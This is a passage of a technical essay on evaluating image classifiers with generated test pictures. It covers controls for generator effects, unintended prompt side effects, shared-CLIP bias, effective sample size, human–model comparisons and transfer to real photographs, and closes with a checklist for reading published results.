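*LAION-C* adds to what older benchmarks show. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they order about one pair of models in six differently. ImageNet accuracy is also an incomplete guide to accuracy on *LAION-C*. Two base-size vision transformers scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet but 36.4% and 47.1% on *LAION-C*. The weaker one was trained on LAION and the stronger one on an expanded set of labelled ImageNet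 photographs, so training on LAION's web images did not guarantee an advantage here. The two models also differ in patch size, which may explain part of the gap.

The overall level of the scores depends partly on how the test was designed. Li and colleagues dropped distortions that current models handled easily, and set the highest strength so that either people or a base-size vision transformer could only guess. This is milder than selecting individual pictures that a model got wrong. But EVA-G's average of 67.5% still reflects the chosen strengths more than how often the model would fail in use.

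*LAION-C* will remain unfamiliar to models only as long as developers keep such pictures out of their training data, and Li and colleagues ask them not to train on it. Borji's licence for D2O also forbids training, and he put a one-pixel green border around every picture to make leaks easier to detect. Someone who generates test pictures can replace a leaked set by changing the seeds. A model won't have memorised the new pictures, but their style will still be familiar if the model was trained on it.

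## Finding out what caused the errors

Generated cartoons differ from real photographs in style, but they also come from a generator, and either difference can lower a classifier's accuracy. To separate the two effects, a tester needs four sets of pictures with the same classes and the same list of possible answers. Suppose one classifier gets these results:

| | Photographic style | Cartoon style | Drop from photograph to cartoon |
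|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Generated | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Drop from real to generated | 10 points | 12 points | |

Someone who compares only the generated cartoons with the real photographs will report a drop of 30 points. The unaltered generated pictures show that 10 of these points have nothing to do with cartoons:

$$80 - 50 = (80 - 70) + (70 - 50)$$

The other 20 points are the drop among generated pictures. The real cartoons test whether that figure also holds for cartoons that people drew. Here the real drop is 18 points, so the two estimates nearly agree. The difference between them is called the interaction:

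$$(70 - 50) - (80 - 62) = 2$$

An interaction of two percentage points is too small to interpret. With 500 independent pictures in each set, its 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, and reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 8,200 pictures per set. The direction of the interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the cartoon style has a larger effect on generated pictures, but in odds its effect is slightly larger on real ones. It divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.33 for generated pictures and by 2.45 for real ones.

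A large interaction would mean that the generated cartoons misstate the effect of style. If the classifier scored 75% on real cartoons, the style would lower its accuracy by only 5 points, and the generated cartoons would exaggerate the problem. If it scored 40%, they would understate it. Real cartoons are the hardest of the four sets to collect, and they rarely have matching photographs. Unaltered generated pictures are nearly as easy to make as the altered ones, so every study can include them.

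### How large the gap is

Borji's 2022 study is hard to interpret because it lacks such a control. The best of its ten models, a ResNeXt-101 trained to predict hashtags on social media images, named only about 60% of the generated pictures correctly and had the right answer among its first five guesses for about 80%. On ImageNet photographs, it scores 85.4% and 97.6%. The 25-point difference in first-guess accuracy is only a rough measure of the gap between generated pictures and photographs, because Borji took his pictures from Twitter posts and Google searches, and they included drawings and unusual objects.

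The model scored below 40% on kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets, while all ten models did very well on pretzels and tractors. The model often mistook kites for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas. The generators may have produced poor images of kites, or the classifiers may have misclassified good ones. Borji wrote that people recognise the pictures easily, but he did not measure this.

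He suggested training and testing a classifier on generated pictures and taking high accuracy as a sign that the pictures are good, but later results show that this would not have settled the question. Marwood and colleagues ran this test with Stable Diffusion and reached 98.5%, although some of their prompts had produced the wrong subject. If every generated "drake" shows the musician, a network learns to label pictures of him as "drake". In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator. It scored 97.9% on new pictures from the same generator and 9.9% on real photographs. High accuracy on generated pictures shows that the pictures of each class are consistent and easy to tell from other classes, but they may still show the wrong thing. It would be better to have people name the pictures, choosing from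 the same list of answers as the classifier.

More controlled comparisons give smaller gaps. After Marwood and colleagues clarified their prompts, an ImageNet classifier lost about 9 points on the generated pictures. When Dünkel and colleagues used textual inversion, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so at least 6 points of its loss came from how the generator interpreted the class names. The gap was much larger in *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), where VGG16's top three guesses included the right answer for about 83.4% of real cats and dogs but only 14.7% of synthetic ones. When accuracy on unaltered synthetic images is that low, a small drop on altered ones isn't evidence of robustness.

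Classifiers may do better on pictures from newer generators than on real photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, and found that classifiers trained on real photographs were more accurate on pictures from the newer ones. Newer generators tend to put the subject in the centre, in plain view, against a blurred or empty background. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on real photographs, 90% on unaltered pictures from such a generator and 65% on its cartoons. The drop from real photographs to cartoons is 15 points, but the drop from unaltered generated pictures to cartoons is 25. Leaving out the unaltered generated pictures as a control can therefore hide a weakness as well as exaggerate it.

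### Telling real from generated

Besides accuracy on unaltered pictures, another sign of a gap is how well a network can tell real pictures from generated ones. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on networks trained to do this, most of which were right more than 98% of the time. A ResNet-50 reached 99.95% on ImageNet photographs and imitations of them, and the weakest of the fully trained networks reached 86%. When both sets came from the same generator, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected from guessing.

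Better generators haven't removed the difference between generated images and photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) had a VLM describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four current generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. A classifier separated the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, even though the descriptions had made their contents similar.

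Generators also differ. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open generators and trained a ResNet-50 to identify which one had made each picture. It was right every time on new prompts. When they shrank the pictures to 2 by 2 pixels, a retrained network was still right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Four pixels hold little more than the colour and brightness of each quarter of the picture, so the differences go well beyond fine detail.

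Detecting generated pictures doesn't measure how much the gap between them and real pictures affects recognition. If a generator put a thin green line along the edge of every picture, a network could identify its pictures perfectly, even if the line never changed the label a classifier assigned. Near-perfect detection is still a reason to measure the classifier's accuracy on unaltered generated pictures.

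A tester can also check whether the gap comes from the pixels or from the content. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, and a component called an autoencoder converts between that version and the pixels. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder keeps their content and adds some of the generator's traces. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained networks on photographs treated this way. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%, depending on the autoencoder. For networks given only the finest detail, it fell from 51.6% to less than 38%. The autoencoder therefore damages fine detail, but this reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy only slightly.

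*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which the team added increasing amounts of generator artefacts to real training images. Any amount reduced accuracy at identifying aircraft models, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed until the artefacts were fairly strong. Both experiments concern training. To test robustness, the tester would instead run the finished classifier on photographs before and after passing them through the autoencoder. If accuracy drops by 2 points on the processed photographs and by 10 on unaltered generated pictures, most of the 10-point drop probably comes from framing, backgrounds and wrongly drawn subjects.

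### Changes that nobody asked for

Comparing against unaltered generated pictures controls for the generator's general effect, but not for the side effects of altering the prompt. If most cartoon dogs in a generator's training data stand on a plain background, asking for a cartoon beagle will often also remove the lawn behind the dog. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their sliders don't eliminate such side effects, so they can't always attribute a failure to the intended alteration.

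Small changes of setting can greatly affect a classifier's error rate. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated plain pictures of a class, then added one phrase to the prompt and compared a ResNet-50's error rates with and without it. All the rates are low because they counted only gross errors, not confusions between closely related classes.

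| Class | Phrase added | Errors on plain pictures | Errors with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% |

With the flower, the network labelled 0.72% of flies "bee", up about 500-fold from 0.0014%. A restyling prompt that happened to put flies on flowers would produce the same errors, and the tester might blame the style for them.

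The liquid in a mug can change a classifier's answer. *3DB* (2021) presents a tool for testing classifiers with rendered scenes. One test used a mug filled with different mixtures of water, coffee and milk. A ResNet-18 gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Milk moved its answers towards "pill bottle", and water moved them towards "bucket" and "cup".

The symptom to look for is a difference between the altered and unaltered pictures in something other than the alteration. A segmentation program can outline the subject in every picture and record its size and position. Suppose it sorts the subjects into large and small:

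| | Share large | Accuracy, large | Accuracy, small | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Cartoon | 40% | 80% | 50% | 62% |

The overall drop is 22 points, but within each size it is only 10. To correct for size, the tester weights the accuracy $A_k$ for cartoons in each size group $k$ by that group's share $w_k$ of the unaltered pictures:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_k w_k A_k = 0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 74\%$$

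The adjusted drop is 10 points, and the other 12 come from the smaller subjects. This adjustment works only for properties that the tester has measured. If the background or pose is hard to measure, the tester can deliberately make the same unwanted change in photographic images, for example with the prompt "a photo of a beagle on a plain white background". If accuracy falls about as far as it did on the cartoons, the background is a likely cause.

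Repeating the test with a second generator is another good check, because generators fill in unspecified details differently. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen-Image drew the largest subjects and often used dark or green backgrounds, while HunyuanImage used a wider field of view and sunlit scenes. A drop that appears with both is less likely to come from one generator's tendencies. Agreement between similar generators, such as HiDream and FLUX.2, is weaker confirmation. When Peng and colleagues trained a network to tell three of the generators apart and then showed it pictures from HiDream, the fourth, it assigned 93% of them to FLUX.2.

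### A generator and a classifier that share CLIP

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. If CLIP misunderstands a class name, the generator may draw the wrong thing, and CLIP may then accept it as correct. Marwood and colleagues tested both CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the same generated pictures:

| Classifier | Real photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
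| ResNet-RS-152, trained on ImageNet | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| CLIP | 70.1% | 86.3% |

CLIP trails by 11 points on the photographs and leads by 14 on the generated pictures. For "nail", Stable Diffusion mostly drew screws, nuts and bolts. In a version of the test with looser prompt guidance, CLIP labelled 84% of the pictures generated for "nail" as "nail", compared with 58% of the photographs of nails.

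A shared misunderstanding explains the results for nails, but probably not the whole reversal. Typical, well-lit pictures are easy for CLIP anyway, and the ResNet had learned ImageNet's peculiarities. For instance, ImageNet's whiskey jugs are clay jars with distinctive labels, but nothing limits a generator to drawing those.

The main warning sign is a CLIP model that does better on generated pictures while other models do worse. People checking the labels would catch the screws. For subtler cases, the tester can use a generator with a different text encoder and see whether CLIP's lead shrinks. Without such a check, CLIP's position in a ranking based on Stable Diffusion pictures is doubtful.

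### Fewer pictures than there seem to be

A thousand pictures can come from a thousand prompts or from 20 prompts with 50 seeds each. Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so a classifier often gets most of them right or most of them wrong. If $n$ is the number of pictures, $m$ the number per prompt and $r$ the correlation between results for the same prompt, the effective sample size is

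$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With 20 prompts, 50 seeds and $r = 0.2$, the thousand pictures give about as much information as 93 independent ones. For an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 9. Adding more seeds helps little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $20 / 0.2 = 100$.

Rewording the prompts doesn't always solve the problem. When Marwood and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for quails of different sizes, positions and photographic styles, it kept producing much the same bird. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a related effect in training, where extra pictures from several newer generators helped less when five pictures came from each caption than when every picture had its own.

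The symptom is that the result changes noticeably when the tester replaces a few prompts. To get accurate error bars, the tester should resample whole prompts with all their pictures, just as they would resample whole photographs with all their edits.

### Unequal comparisons with people

A gap between people and models can come from the conditions of the test. Peng and colleagues asked people which of two generators had made a picture. People were right 62.6% of the time, while a ResNet-50 was almost perfect. But people had seen nine examples from each generator, and the network had trained on about 3,200. When the team trained the network on only ten pictures per generator, it scored 61.0% on a harder task with four generators. Advising people to compare style, texture and background raised their score to 71.6%.

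The two tasks have different levels of guessing, so the raw scores aren't comparable. With $k$ equally likely options, a common correction for an accuracy of $p$ is

$$\frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The correction for guessing gives 25% for the people without advice and 48% for the network with ten pictures per generator. The network still does better, but by much less than in the original comparison. The correction assumes that everyone either knows the answer or guesses at random, which is only roughly true.

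Recognition tests often favor people over classifiers. People may have unlimited time, choose among 16 broad categories while the classifier chooses among 1,000 narrow ones, or have their unclear answers left out. A fair test gives both the same pictures and options and treats unusable answers the same way. Viewing time has no exact equivalent for a network, so it is best to test people at a short and a long exposure and report both results.

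### Whether the errors carry over to real photographs

A tester may have ruled out all these causes and still not know whether the classifier will make the same errors on real pictures. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a minimum standard for synthetic tests: they may give different accuracies from real data, but they must rank the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, it is

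$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A generated test can have a high $\rho$ and still make the error that matters most, which is ranking the wrong model first. If it swaps the best two of five models and ranks the other three correctly, $\rho$ is 0.9.

There is fairly encouraging evidence that models rank similarly on synthetic and real images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between accuracy on artificially degraded pictures and accuracy on pictures from real adverse conditions. The models it tests label every pixel instead of the whole picture, though, and the degradations are simple filters. Kassaw and colleagues also found that most of the artificial occluders they tried produced much the same model rankings as real ones.

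Odunlami and colleagues tested 90 network designs on real and generated pictures of big cats and bears. Networks that made more errors on generated pictures tended to make more on real ones. When Qwen-Image generated the pictures, errors on them explained 92% of the variation in errors on real ones, but the correlation was weaker for the other generators. Every network was trained only on generated pictures, whereas robustness tests usually examine classifiers trained on real ones. None of the pictures were deliberately altered, so the result doesn't show that a drop in accuracy on generated cartoons predicts the drop on real ones.

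The same team proved that good results on generated pictures guarantee nothing by themselves. Let $P$ stand for real pictures and $Q$ for generated ones, with two possible labels and no overlap between the two kinds of picture. Let $y^*$ be the best possible classifier and $\varepsilon$ any small number. A sufficiently flexible family of networks then contains a classifier $h$ with

$$\text{err}_Q(h) \le \text{err}_Q(y^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{err}_P(h) \ge 1 - \text{err}_P(y^*) - \varepsilon$$

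Researchers built a network that classifies generated pictures almost perfectly but gets nearly every real one wrong. They trained it on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with reversed labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on the generated pictures and 99.25% on the real ones. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce this network, but its existence proves that testing on generated pictures alone, however many there are, can't make a tester certain of how a network will perform on real ones.

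Other studies tested whether individual failures also occurred in real photographs. *3DB* recreated rendered scenes in a studio and photographed them. For each object, it used five renderings that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Since half of the chosen renderings were failures, chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.70. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to render. This is the most direct evidence of transfer among these studies, but it concerns rendered household objects seen from different angles, not images from a diffusion model.

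Wiles and colleagues used plain generated pictures of the same class as their baseline, so the generator's general effect can't explain the increase in errors. The failures also recurred with other generators. The researchers then used Google Image Search to look for photographs matching descriptions of the failures, such as a fly on a flower, and found real pictures on which the ResNet-50 made similar mistakes. But a search for examples shows only that a failure occurs in real photographs. To estimate how often, the tester would need a random sample of real flies on flowers and another of flies elsewhere.

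The check can also start from real photographs. *PRIME* (2023) describes a method that finds groups of photographs on which a classifier does unusually badly or well. To validate the method, the team turned the groups into captions, generated 50 pictures for each caption and tested the classifier again. Anyone planning to use a generator can do the same with a weakness already known from photographs. If the generated pictures don't reproduce that weakness, they are unlikely to reveal unknown weaknesses reliably.

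### Judging a published result

Someone reading a paper that reports a large drop can check the following points. The first few can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Look for accuracy on unaltered pictures from the same generator with the same settings. If it is missing, the size of the drop is unknown.
2. Find out how the team chose the final pictures. If it kept only those that some model got wrong, the scores don't estimate ordinary accuracy.
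3. See who checked that the pictures show both the class and the alteration, and look at some of the errors. For edited photographs, look for a harmless edit as a control.
4. Compare the subject's size, pose and background in altered and unaltered pictures.
5. Count the prompts or source photographs, not just the pictures, and check that the error bars allow for this.
6. Check whether a tested model shares CLIP with the generator or the filter, and whether its training data included the style under test.
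7. If the paper compares models with people, compare the answer options, the viewing time and the treatment of unclear answers.
8. Look for the same drop with a second generator and, above all, on real pictures with the same alteration.
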